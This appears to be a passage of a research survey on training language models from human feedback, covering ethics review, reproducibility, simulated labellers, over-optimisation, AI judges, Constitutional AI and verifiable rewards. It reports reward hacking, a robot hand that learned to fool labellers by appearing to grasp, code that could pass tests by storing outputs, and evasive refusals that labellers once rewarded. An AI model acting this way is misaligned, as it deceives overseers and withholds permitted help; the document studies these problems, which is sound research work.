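*The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (Hawkins and Mittelstadt, 2023) reports that no crowdsourcing paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS mentioned ethics review in 2018 or 2019. The share was 18% in 2020 and 19% in 2021, the year the conference introduced a checklist that asks about review, so the checklist can't explain much of the rise. The paper also reports that 72% of psychology papers that used Mechanical Turk in 2021 mentioned review. Psychologists mostly study the workers' behaviour, but even among NeurIPS papers that did the same,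 the share was only 45%.

McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, gives a higher figure of 54% for NeurIPS in 2021–2022, and 10% for AAAI, another large conference. McKee used a language model to read the papers and counted all original data from people, not just crowdsourced data.

The rules leave authors a lot of discretion. The code of ethics at ICLR, another leading conference, lists annotators among the people for whom authors should consider ethical approval. The language-processing association's checklist treats annotators and human subjects as separate groups. NeurIPS uses its checklist to ask authors whether they described the risks, told participants about them and obtained approval, but whether approval is required depends on the country and institution.

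Recent papers show how researchers use that discretion. *ReasoningShield* (2025) answers "N/A" on ethics review because its human experts "only annotated" text for safety. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gives the same answer and explains that paid annotation falls below its institution's threshold for review. For *MemArena* (2026), three unpaid annotators judged model outputs, and the researchers judged the risk minimal themselves and did not seek review. All three positions are defensible for labelling a fixed set of texts, but researchers who follow them in a live study could fail to notice when they start studying their labellers.

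### Companies and other countries

A company that takes no federal research money and hasn't agreed to follow the Common Rule can run a live study without an IRB. Some companies have set up their own review committees, including Microsoft Research in 2013 and Google DeepMind in 2019, according to McKee, who works at DeepMind. Companies can also train on their customers' choices under their terms of service. Shmueli and colleagues worry that treating every crowdworker as a human subject would have a "chilling effect" on universities and put them at a disadvantage to industry.

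Moving the study abroad doesn't necessarily help. Hawkins and Mittelstadt count more than 80 countries with processes similar to IRB review, and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore uses the US definition of a human subject almost word for word in *What Is a Human Subject*. The details do vary. For example, Zurich's advice is non-binding.

### How much review deters

Many universities publish how long approval takes. Their figures cover all kinds of research and don't list AI studies separately. The table gives the median number of days from submission to decision, taken from the University of Michigan's *U-M HRPP Metrics* (2025), Indiana's quarterly report and AAHRPP (2022), which accredits review programmes.

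| Institution | Exempt | Expedited | Full board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, behavioural research, 2025 fiscal year | 10.5 | 33 | 55 |
| Indiana, range of quarterly medians | 9–13 | 17–22.5 | 14–39 |
| Accredited academic institutions, 2021 | 12 | 22 | 43.5 |

Michigan's numbers are averages of four quarterly medians. Few studies go to the full board. At the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, 61% of reviews in the 2025 fiscal year were exempt, 27% expedited and 2% full (*IRB Data for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2025). An exempt study waits about two weeks, far less than the months a badly organised live loop can take.

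Companies' choices are stronger evidence that ethics review isn't the main obstacle. OpenAI's researchers didn't list it among their reasons for giving up their live loop, and Anthropic and Meta also chose to collect judgements in rounds. If review were the main obstacle, companies with more freedom should have done much more live training.

There is little evidence that ethics review deters researchers. The "chilling effect" was a prediction, and Shmueli and colleagues offered no cases of researchers who had dropped a study. Such cases would be hard to find, since abandoned studies rarely lead to papers. Machine learning researchers also have less experience with review boards than psychologists do, so the process may put them off more than the waiting times suggest.

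Ethics review probably deters few teams that only want labels. But a university study of whether a model learns to mislead its judges could wait two months for a full board review and another week or two for approval of each design change. That delay may be enough to make a student with a conference deadline go back to using a released dataset.

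## Making results repeatable and comparable: seeds, benchmarks and simulated people

Researchers can't repeat a live study exactly, because people will answer differently the second time, and each answer changes what the next person sees. This also makes it hard to compare training methods fairly. Many researchers therefore develop and compare methods with simulated people, which reproduce some results of human studies well and others not at all.

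### Why a live run happens only once

Training a model involves many random choices, such as the order of the examples and the words the policy samples. A program generates these choices from a starting number called the seed. With the same seed, code and data, an offline run gives almost the same result every time. A researcher can then change only the seed to measure how much of a result was luck.

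Fixing the random seed doesn't make labellers' choices repeatable. Suppose the labeller in the first run prefers summary A of the beach post, but the labeller in the second run prefers B. The reward model then updates differently, the policy writes slightly different summaries, and the next labeller gets a pair that nobody saw in the first run. These differences build up until the two runs have few questions in common. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, contrast this with most labelling work, where the questions come from a fixed dataset.

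Hiring the same people again wouldn't make the results repeatable, because people get tired, gain experience and sometimes change their minds about the same question. Their answers also depend on the order of the questions, since a mediocre summary may look better straight after a terrible one.

The original team can publish a log of every output and answer. Others can then check the analysis or train on the log, though training on it is offline. They cannot use the log to test a different live algorithm, because that algorithm would have required answers about different outputs.

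### Noise in the judging and noise in the training

Suppose a team has trained one policy live and another offline, and asks people which one writes better summaries. If people really prefer the live policy's summaries 55% of the time, how many comparisons does the team need to tell this from a coin toss? The standard formula is

n = [z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ is the win rate if the policies are equally good (0.5) and p₁ is the win rate the team hopes to detect (0.55). The usual 5% significance level gives z₁ = 1.96 and means that the team would wrongly declare a difference between two equal policies one time in 20. A power of 80% gives z₂ = 0.84 and means that the team would detect a true 55% win rate four times out of five. Then

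n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.497)² / 0.05² ≈ 780

Detecting a 60% win rate would take about 190 comparisons, while detecting a 52% win rate would take about 4,900. At 40 cents each, including Prolific's academic fee, 780 comparisons cost about $310.

That is affordable, but it only shows which of these two policies is better. Another live run might have produced a better or worse policy. If the true win rates of policies from different runs have a standard deviation of s, and the team makes n comparisons on each of R runs, the standard error of the method's average win rate is about

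√(s²/R + 0.25/(nR))

The first term comes from the training and the second from the judging. The table assumes that s is 3 percentage points and that the offline opponent stays the same.

| Design | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 run, 780 comparisons | 3.5 |
| 1 run, 1,000,000 comparisons | 3.0 |
| 5 runs, 156 comparisons each | 2.2 |
| 5 runs, 780 comparisons each | 1.6 |

With a single run, even a million comparisons hardly help. The team also couldn't calculate the standard error, because estimating s requires several training runs, and a live run with 20,000 labels costs about $8,000.

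Variation between training runs may explain an odd result from Ziegler's team. Their labellers preferred a policy trained on 30,000 labels to one trained on 60,000, by 60% to 40%. If they compared 1,024 texts, as in the team's other tests, the standard error from the judging alone is about 1.6 points, far too small to explain a ten-point departure from 50%. Variation between runs is a more likely cause, but only repeated runs could confirm it.

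In a live study, s also includes differences between the people who took part. The studies that Kaufmann and colleagues surveyed generally had fewer than 20 labellers, so one person's habits could affect a whole run. Many papers didn't report who gave the feedback.

### What happened when researchers repeated human evaluations

Language researchers have tested an easier case, in which new people judge the outputs of the same finished systems. Most published studies can't be repeated even in this way. *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) estimated that only about 5% of human evaluations could be repeated from public information, or about 20% with the original researchers' help. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (2023) describes a search for experiments to repeat. Only 13% of papers were suitable, and all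 but one of the experiments selected turned out to have flaws that made it doubtful whether they were worth repeating.

Several laboratories later repeated experiments with detailed help from the original researchers. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports eight new repetitions of six experiments. The last column of the table shows how many pairs of systems ranked in the same order as in the original experiment.

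| What people judged | Number of judges | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| How informative summaries were | 7 | 6 of 6 |
| Whether paraphrases kept the meaning | 120 in each repetition | 6 of 6 in both repetitions |
| Readability of questions about children's stories | 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Whether rewritten sentences kept the meaning | 6 | 6 of 15 |
| Factual errors in scientific definitions | 2 | 1 of 3 |
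| Overall quality of summaries | 4 | 1 of 1 in one repetition, 0 of 1 in the other |

Some of the repeated studies gave very different results. In the original study of scientific definitions, the two judges agreed that 16%, 33% and 67% of the three systems' definitions contained errors. The new judges put the figures at 57%, 51% and 54%, which would make the systems about equally bad. In the study of rewritten sentences, the system that originally scored best came last in the repetition.

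Across 26 experiments from 2023 to 2025, results tended to be more repeatable when the experiments used more judges and allowed fewer possible answers. Choosing between outputs also worked somewhat better than scoring them one at a time, which is encouraging for RLHF. But a live study uses human judgements both to train the policy and to evaluate it, and only the evaluation resembles these experiments.

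### Why benchmarks exclude people

A benchmark is a shared set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so that researchers can compare methods from different laboratories. It needs three things that are hard to get from people.

Developing a method can take dozens of training runs with different settings. A program that simulates human feedback responds immediately, so a researcher can try a change and see the result the same day. With real people, each run requires another round of recruitment and labelling.

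If a policy trained on human choices does badly, the learning algorithm may have failed or the people may have chosen badly. Researchers can't look up what the people really wanted, but in a video game they can compare the policy's behaviour with the true score.

The same judge should evaluate all the methods being compared, even when different laboratories test them months apart. Human judges differ between laboratories, and within a laboratory they get better at the task over time, which favours whichever method is tested last.

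For these reasons, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) left people out of *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning from preferences. They wrote that real human input would be ideal but "prohibitive" because it makes testing new algorithms too slow. They also wrote that nobody has access to a person's true reward function. Earlier researchers had mostly used a simulated person who never made a mistake. *B-Pref* instead used six simulated teachers, five of them designed to choose imperfectly.

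The policy controls a simulated robot, and each teacher compares two short clips of its behaviour. Suppose the true reward adds up to 12 points in clip A and 11 in clip B.

| Teacher | How it chooses | Its answer here |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Picks the clip with more points | Always A |
| Stochastic | Picks at random, with probabilities from the Bradley–Terry formula | A 73% of the time |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer one time in ten | A 90% of the time |
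| Skip | Rejects the question if neither clip reaches a minimum score | No answer if the minimum is above 12 |
| Equal | Calls the clips equal if their scores are close | A tie if the threshold is above 1 |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of the clip | A or B, depending on when each earned its points |

The myopic teacher multiplies each reward by 0.9 for every step between it and the end of the clip, so a point earned ten steps before the end counts as 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The stochastic teacher multiplies the scores by an adjustable constant, which *B-Pref* sets to 1. When the constant is zero, the teacher chooses at random, and as the constant grows, its choices approach the oracle's.

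Lee and Smith's team tested two algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs for each condition. Both algorithms learned fairly well from the oracle, skip and equal teachers but often did badly with the mistake and stochastic teachers. With a four-legged robot, training worked better with the equal and skip teachers than with the oracle. Neither result would have shown up in tests that used only the oracle.

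Simulation is convenient because repeated runs require so many answers. In one of the team's experiments, each run used 2,000 answers, so ten runs of a single variant needed 20,000. Christiano's contractors took three to five seconds per answer. At that rate, one variant on one task would take 17 to 28 hours of human work.

The teachers still differ from people. Each has only one fault, although researchers could combine several. None gets tired, answers late or misunderstands the instructions. More importantly for alignment research, they read the true reward directly, so a policy can't deceive them with misleading appearances as it can human judges. Kaufmann and colleagues describe an OpenAI experiment in which a robot hand learned to look as if it was grasping a ball without doing so, because the labellers were watching flat video and couldn't judge depth.

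### AlpacaFarm: thirteen simulated crowdworkers

*AlpacaFarm*, a Stanford project from 2023, simulates people who judge text. Unusually, its team also trained models on real human choices and checked whether the results matched those from simulated choices.

The task was to follow simple written instructions, such as listing skills for software engineers. The team trained Meta's LLaMA 7B on 10,000 example answers, then sampled pairs of answers from it to 10,000 further instructions and collected both human and simulated choices between the two answers in each pair.

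For the human choices, the team kept the 16 of 34 Mechanical Turk candidates who agreed with the researchers more than 70% of the time. These workers earned a median of $21 an hour. Labelling the training pairs cost $3,000, and evaluating one finished model cost another $242.

To build the simulator, the team first asked GPT-4 to choose between answers. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three human annotators 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%). But its choices were too consistent. When the team repeated the same questions, GPT-4's choices varied much less than those of different people.

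The team therefore created 13 simulated annotators from several OpenAI models, with different instructions, examples and numbers of questions per request. During training, the team reversed a random 25% of their answers to imitate people's inconsistency, but it left out this extra noise during evaluation.

The simulated labels cost $6 per 1,000 for training and $12 per 1,000 for evaluation, compared with $300 per 1,000 for human labels.

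The main test compared a pipeline in which the simulator supplied the training labels and evaluated the finished models with one in which people did both. The table shows how often each model's answers beat those of an older OpenAI model, Davinci003. PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm most often used in RLHF. Best-of-1,024 generates 1,024 answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, and expert iteration trains the model to imitate answers chosen this way.

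| Method | Win rate with simulated people | Win rate with real people |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1,024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Imitating 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Imitating 10,000 examples | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Imitating only the preferred answers | 36.6% | 37.9% |

The two rankings differ only in the order of the models trained on 10,000 and 52,000 examples. Their Spearman correlation is 0.94, where 1 means the rankings are identical. The better-known figure of 0.98 includes models that the team evaluated but didn't train, such as GPT-4 and the original LLaMA. Some of these were so much better or worse than the rest that ranking them was easy.

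Only four of the six methods in the table learn from preferences, and both pipelines ranked them in the same order. This is good evidence that the simulator can identify the better method when the differences are fairly large, but weaker evidence that it can do so when methods perform similarly. The size of the improvement also sometimes differed between pipelines. PPO beat its starting model by about 10 points in both, but best-of-1,024 gained 8 points with simulated people and 6 with real ones.

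The team also compared how performance changed as training raised the reward model's score. With human labels, win rates rose and then fell, because the policy began to exploit errors in the reward model. The 13 noisy annotators reproduced this pattern, but a single GPT-4 judge did not, so a researcher who used only GPT-4 would have concluded that much longer training was safe.

However, the more realistic simulator produced worse models. In human evaluations, the PPO model trained on its noisy annotators won 43% of the time, slightly less than the model it started from (44%). PPO models won 50% of the time when trained on the single GPT-4 judge and 55% when trained on human choices. A consistent judge is therefore better for training a model that people will use, even though a simulator that imitates human inconsistency is better for studying methods.

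*AlpacaFarm* covers only simple instructions without follow-up questions, and every model the team trained started from LLaMA 7B. The crowdworkers also preferred long answers, which other people might not. The main limitation for a live study is that the team collected preference labels only on the starting model's answers, never on new outputs from an updated policy, so the close match between rankings is weak evidence about live methods.

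### Measuring over-optimisation without people

Over-optimisation is reward hacking that goes far enough to lower true quality. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good once people make it a target. The best-known study of over-optimisation in RLHF, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used no new human labels, because measuring many small effects would have taken too many.

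The OpenAI team instead treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters as the ground truth. This model had learned from human choices in an earlier project. The team used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between three million and three billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised outputs against each proxy and checked how the gold score changed.

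It measured how far a policy had moved with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)] over the policy's own outputs, where ρ is the starting model as before. The formulas use its square root, d. For best-of-n, which picks the highest-scoring of n outputs, the gold score was

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it was

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, α determines how fast quality first improves, and β determines how strongly over-optimisation counteracts that improvement.

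Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n. The gold score rises to 1.25 at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, then falls back to zero at d = 5. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, and it reaches the peak's value of d² = 6.25 when n is about 1,400. Choosing among more outputs than that would lower the gold score, even though the proxy's score would keep rising.

The team proposed the best-of-n formula based on results for up to 1,000 outputs, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies allowed more improvement before quality fell. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, whatever their size.

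The formula for reinforcement learning also gives a prediction about fresh feedback. If training covers the same total distance in k rounds, with new labels and a new proxy each time, the final gold score should increase by

βd log k

Going from one round to four would therefore help as much as going from four to 16. The team calculated this rather than testing it, and assumed that α and β stay the same in every round. The result roughly matches the shrinking gains Wolf and colleagues found over four rounds, but their labels came from a reward model too.

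Later researchers kept the same approach. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the reinforcement learning formula to methods such as DPO and uses GPT-4's choices to measure quality. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs. They call this "a real-world annotation setup", although the labels came from the model and not from people.

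They found that the improvement grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that training allows. If K is large enough and constants are ignored, going from 10,000 comparisons to 300,000 increases the improvement by only about 17%. All the comparisons were of outputs from one fixed policy, so the result doesn't show how much labels on fresh outputs would add.

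*AlpacaFarm* found the same rise and fall of quality with human labels, so it isn't just an artefact of simulation. But α and β may not be the same with people. The OpenAI team warned that its results might not transfer, because the gold and proxy models may make similar mistakes. The gold model also made no random errors, and the experiment couldn't measure the harm from outputs that fool the judge.

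### How well models predict people's choices

A simulator can rank methods correctly without predicting every individual choice if its mistakes cancel out. More recent tests show that whether the ranking is correct depends on which model is used as the judge.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested five language models as judges on 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between answers from two anonymous AI systems. The comparisons covered nine systems, which form 36 pairs. The last column shows how many pairs each judge put in the same order as the human voters.

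| Judge | Agreement with individual votes (kappa) | Pairs in the voters' order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 30 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 30 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 21 of 36 |

All the kappas are low, partly because each comparison has only one vote and people often disagree. Researchers and crowdworkers on Anthropic's 2022 project had a similar kappa, 0.26. Yet two of the judges recovered almost the whole ranking, while Luna did little better than chance. The larger Claude models matched the voters less well than the small one, so a team can't simply choose the most capable judge. (They may still have been right more often, since a popular answer isn't always a correct one.)

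Collecting more answers from the same judge doesn't fix a mismatch with human preferences. On 23 pairs of systems with a clear human preference, Haiku and Flash-Lite each reliably found the right winner on 22 with only 25 comparisons per pair. Luna failed on 16, even with up to 100 comparisons per pair. Its errors came mostly from bias rather than noise, and the formula for the number of comparisons accounts only for noise.

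A second judge isn't a dependable check either. On comparisons where Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite all chose a winner, all three disagreed with the voter 15.8% of the time. If their disagreements were independent, this would happen 3.5% of the time. The voter may have made an odd choice in some of these cases, so the models weren't necessarily wrong, but their agreement can't replace a comparison with people.

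Giving a model information about a particular person doesn't necessarily make it much better at predicting that person's answers. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested "digital twins", language models that answer questions as a specific individual would. Their accuracy was 0.748 (1 is perfect) with detailed information about the person and 0.746 with only demographic information, while random answers scored 0.629. The twins' answers also varied less than people's, and their average correlation with the real answers was about 0.2. The study didn't test choices between AI outputs, but it gives reason to doubt that a simulator can reproduce how one labeller differs from another.

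### What to conclude from a simulated result

Simulation is a good way to find bugs, compare many versions of a method and study a mechanism such as over-optimisation. If an algorithm collapses when one answer in ten is wrong, its developer should fix that before paying people for feedback. The ranking of methods in simulation is also reasonable evidence of how they would rank with real people, if the differences are large and the simulator has ranked similar methods correctly before.

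It is much harder to simulate how much human work a method will save. A simulated comparison usually counts labels, but Kaufmann and colleagues point out that some questions take people longer than others. If one method needs 10,000 easy choices at 30 seconds each and another needs 6,000 hard ones at a minute each, the second needs 40% fewer labels but takes 100 hours of work instead of 83. This could happen in practice because algorithms that choose the most informative questions may ask about outputs that are nearly equal. In *B-Pref*, selecting questions by uncertainty produced more ties than the other selection methods. The same caution applies to the tenfold saving that Asghari and colleagues found with a simulated person.

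Simulations can also understate how well a method works with people. Christiano's team found that human feedback sometimes worked better than the oracle's, probably because people also rewarded progress towards the goal. A team that rejects every method that fails with an oracle could therefore miss one that works with people.

A sensible compromise is to compare many methods in simulation and then test the best two with people. With three live runs per method and 20,000 labels per run, the human stage would cost about $48,000, compared with $160,000 for the study of four algorithms with five runs each. Before choosing the two methods, the team should check the simulator against a few hundred human choices about outputs from late in training.

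For a study of whether a model learns to mislead people, simulation can test the software but can't show which weaknesses real people have.

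## Replacing people with a model during training

AI feedback, also called RLAIF, avoids most of the obstacles of a live study with people. A model returns judgements within seconds at any hour, costs little and needs no ethics review, so researchers can collect new judgements as often as they like.

### How Constitutional AI works

The best-known example comes from Anthropic, which had just trained an assistant on crowdworkers' choices. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) kept the human labels of helpfulness but replaced the human labels of harmlessness with a model's. Training started from a model that had learned only to be helpful and would assist with almost anything.

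1. The researchers write a constitution, a list of 16 short principles about avoiding harm. One asks for the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.
2. The helpful model answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app.
3. A program picks a principle at random and asks the model to criticise its own answer. The model writes that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. The program then asks for a rewrite, and the new answer advises against the plan. This happens four times per prompt.
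4. The researchers train a fresh language model to imitate the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.
5. The new model writes two answers to each provocative prompt. A separate feedback model reads both, along with one of the principles, and chooses between them.
6. The researchers fit a reward model to these choices and to the human choices about helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as in RLHF.

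The label in step 5 is a probability. Suppose the feedback model gives a 6% chance to "A" as its next word and a 2% chance to "B". Scaling these to add up to 100% gives 75% and 25%, so the reward model learns that A is probably but not certainly better. When the team let the feedback model reason before choosing, it gave almost all the probability to one answer every time, and policies trained on those labels gave more extreme answers. The team fixed this by keeping the probabilities between 40% and 60%.

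Large models did about equally well when asked to rewrite an answer directly, without the self-criticism in step 3. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated. The team kept the step because it makes the model's reasoning easier to follow.

Crowdworkers judged the assistant trained on AI labels less harmful than one trained on human labels for harmlessness, but the comparison was biased towards the AI labels. The workers who supplied the older human labels had often rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". For the final comparison, Anthropic told workers to prefer replies that engage with the question and explain any refusal. The assistant trained on human labels was therefore judged under different instructions from those used to collect its labels. The experiment shows that AI labels can work well, but it doesn't show that they beat human labels collected under the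 same instructions.

### Where people remained

People still made 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness, about 43% of the reward model's data. The feedback model made the other 182,831, which were for harmlessness. People also wrote roughly 178,000 of the training prompts, while a language model wrote 1.1 million. To evaluate 24 versions of the models, crowdworkers made more than 18,000 further comparisons.

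The 16 principles were the shortest human contribution and the most influential. Each guided about 11,000 of the 182,831 AI labels, so a badly worded principle could do far more damage than a careless crowdworker. Bai and colleagues chose the principles in what they call a "fairly ad hoc" way and thought that a larger group of people should revise them. After too much training, the assistant scolded users or told them they were "valid, valued, and cared for", whatever they had asked. The researchers noticed this by reading its answers, and rewrote some principles to discourage it.

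### Why Anthropic replaced the labels

Some of the team's reasons were practical. If researchers change their minds about what the model should do, they can edit a principle and generate new labels instead of collecting them from people again. AI feedback also needs less human work and could spare people the "unsavory" job of tricking models into harmful replies.

Another aim was to eliminate evasive answers, and the reason for using AI judges to do this was also largely practical. Human labellers could have followed the new instructions about evasiveness, as the crowdworkers in the final comparison did, but they would have had to relabel the old data.

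Two of the reasons would remain even if human labels were free and instant. One is that RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of labels, too many for anyone to read through and work out their combined effect on a model. A list of 16 principles is short enough to read, although it leaves open how the feedback model will interpret them. The other reason is scalable oversight, and the team set two conditions for using AI systems to provide it: the supervising model must improve along with the model it supervises, and it must remain aligned. Their experiment tested neither condition, since crowdworkers could still judge the answers.

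Models also tend to label more consistently than people. *TaP* (2025), a project that generates preference data automatically, compared people's and language models' judgments of the same 300 pairs of answers. The models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, compared with just under 80% for people. Consistent labels are easier to learn from, though they can still be wrong.

### Using the judge directly as the reward

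Constitutional AI still fits a reward model to the AI labels, and that reward model becomes less reliable as the policy changes. Lee and colleagues avoided this in the second variant of their method, where the judge itself scores every new output. It assigns a probability to each score from 1 to 10, and the reward is the average:

s(y|x) = Σ i × P(i|y, x), summed over i from 1 to 10

If the judge gives the summary of the beach post a 20% chance of scoring 6, a 50% chance of 7 and a 30% chance of 8, the probability-weighted average is 7.1. The team then rescaled scores to lie between −1 and 1.

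When both methods used the same small judge, people preferred summaries from this direct method to those from a policy trained through a reward model 60% of the time. For helpful conversation, the policy started as a copy of the judge model, and people still preferred the trained version to the original 66% of the time.

The direct method is as close to live feedback as training can get, because the judge assesses each output before the policy learns from it. But it requires more computation as the number of outputs grows, since the judge has to process every one. Fresh outputs also don't correct the judge's own biases, a weakness it shares with the reward model in Lanchantin's experiments.

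### How AI labels compare with human labels

Lee and colleagues made the best-known direct comparison in the same 2023 study. They trained one policy on human labels and another on labels from Google's PaLM 2, then had people evaluate both.

| What people judged | Trained on AI labels | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
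| Replies rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

In direct comparisons with the policy trained on human labels, the policy trained on AI labels won 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpfulness. Both policies beat the starting model partly by writing longer summaries. After a correction for length, their win rates against it fell from 71% and 73% to 59% and 61%, still two points apart. The team estimated that an AI label cost 6 cents and a human label 67 cents.

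AI labels did as well as human ones here even though they matched people's choices less closely. The reward model fitted to AI labels predicted 74% of new human choices between summaries, and the one fitted to human labels predicted 79%. Unlike a careful person, the AI judge also sometimes chose by position. When the team swapped the order of two summaries, the largest PaLM 2 model chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, and the smallest did in 56%, so the team asked every question in both orders and averaged the answers. Swapping is still necessary with newer judges. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that one of their stronger judges changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the answers were swapped.

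Because the human labels were offline data, the study can't tell us how AI feedback compares with people who judge the policy's latest outputs.

Later results depend more on the task. According to *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), AI feedback sometimes made models more harmless but less correct, which led one team to combine it with human feedback. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared checks by language models and by people on public preference data used to train a reward model. Checks by language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while checks by people raised it by 2.3 points.

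What the people had to work with made a large difference. In a second test, the starting score was 71.0:

| How people labelled the data | Score |
|---|---|
| With only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| With notes by a language model on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| With these notes, search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 |

The gain from unaided people is too small to trust, because the datasets the team compared could differ by up to 0.6 points on their own. The best labels came from people who looked things up and used AI tools but made the final decision themselves. That takes time, which is scarce in a live loop, so a crowdworker with a minute to answer is closer to the first row of the table than the last.

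AI and human judgements also diverge when people grade on a scale. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave recent models the same criteria that human raters had used to grade seven sets of texts. On essays by language learners, three LLM judges gave the same grade as the human raters only 14–30% of the time, whereas a single rater matched the other raters 51% of the time. The judges were mostly too strict. The criteria may have left out conventions that the raters followed, which a few examples might have conveyed to the models.

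On answers to questions from Reddit, the same judges scored 65–72%, compared with 55% for individual raters. But a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer scored 68%. High agreement with people may therefore be weak evidence that a judge has assessed the content.

### Why more judges don't solve the problem

Taking the majority vote of several AI judges can reduce errors, but how much depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose nine judges each choose the better of two summaries correctly 70% of the time. The majority will be right about 90% of the time if their mistakes are unrelated, but only 70% of the time, the same as a single judge, if they all make the same mistakes.

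Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured where real judges fall between these extremes. Nine models from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer that most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct. The best single model was right 71.8% of the time, and the nine models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time. If the models' mistakes had been unrelated, the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, where fewer than one would be expected by chance.

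The number of independent votes in a panel is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Here φ was 0.39, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1/0.39, or 2.6. Choosing models from different companies didn't help much: the three pairs with the most similar errors each combined two companies. Asking the models to reason first made their errors more alike. On a task closer to RLHF, choosing the better of two answers, the nine were worth about two votes.

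Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on these sentence tasks. This is probably somewhat too high, because human votes also defined the correct answers and the estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable. Still, the difference is large, and newer models have the same problem. Rao and Callison-Burch compared LLM judges with a fast classifier that picks a grade without writing out any reasoning. When the classifier was confidently wrong, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, whereas unrelated errors would have matched about 50% of the time. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.5 votes.

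Asking one judge repeatedly helps even less. Yang and colleagues found that a small model correctly judged 46.3% of a set of deliberately misleading comparisons with one vote and 48.2% with five.

These errors matter more in training than in evaluation. The reward model largely averages out unrelated slips by labellers, but when a whole panel overrates the same kind of answer, the labels look clean because they are unanimous, and the policy learns to produce that kind of answer.

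### Rewards that need no judge

For some tasks a program can replace both the person and the AI judge, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running code against a set of tests. Researchers call the resulting scores verifiable rewards. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, lists their advantages: a program gives the same score every time, costs almost nothing, and can't be flattered. The last advantage holds only if passing the check is the same as doing the task, since code that only stores the right outputs for the test cases would also pass.

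*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose checker tests whether a program provably meets its specification. The model wrote eight attempts at each problem, and a single training run used the checker about 199,662 times. At a minute per check, a person would have needed about 3,300 hours. Even with automatic checking, late in training the model kept improving on its training problems while its results on other problems got worse.

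Verifiable rewards became a major research topic in 2025, when models trained with them made rapid progress in reasoning. As Liu and colleagues noted that year, simple rules can't capture most of what people want from an answer. Human preferences therefore kept a role in training, but a smaller one, mainly for qualities such as helpfulness and tone. *What Broke & Why* advises making a task checkable wherever possible. This advice also gives researchers a reason to choose tasks that are easy to check.

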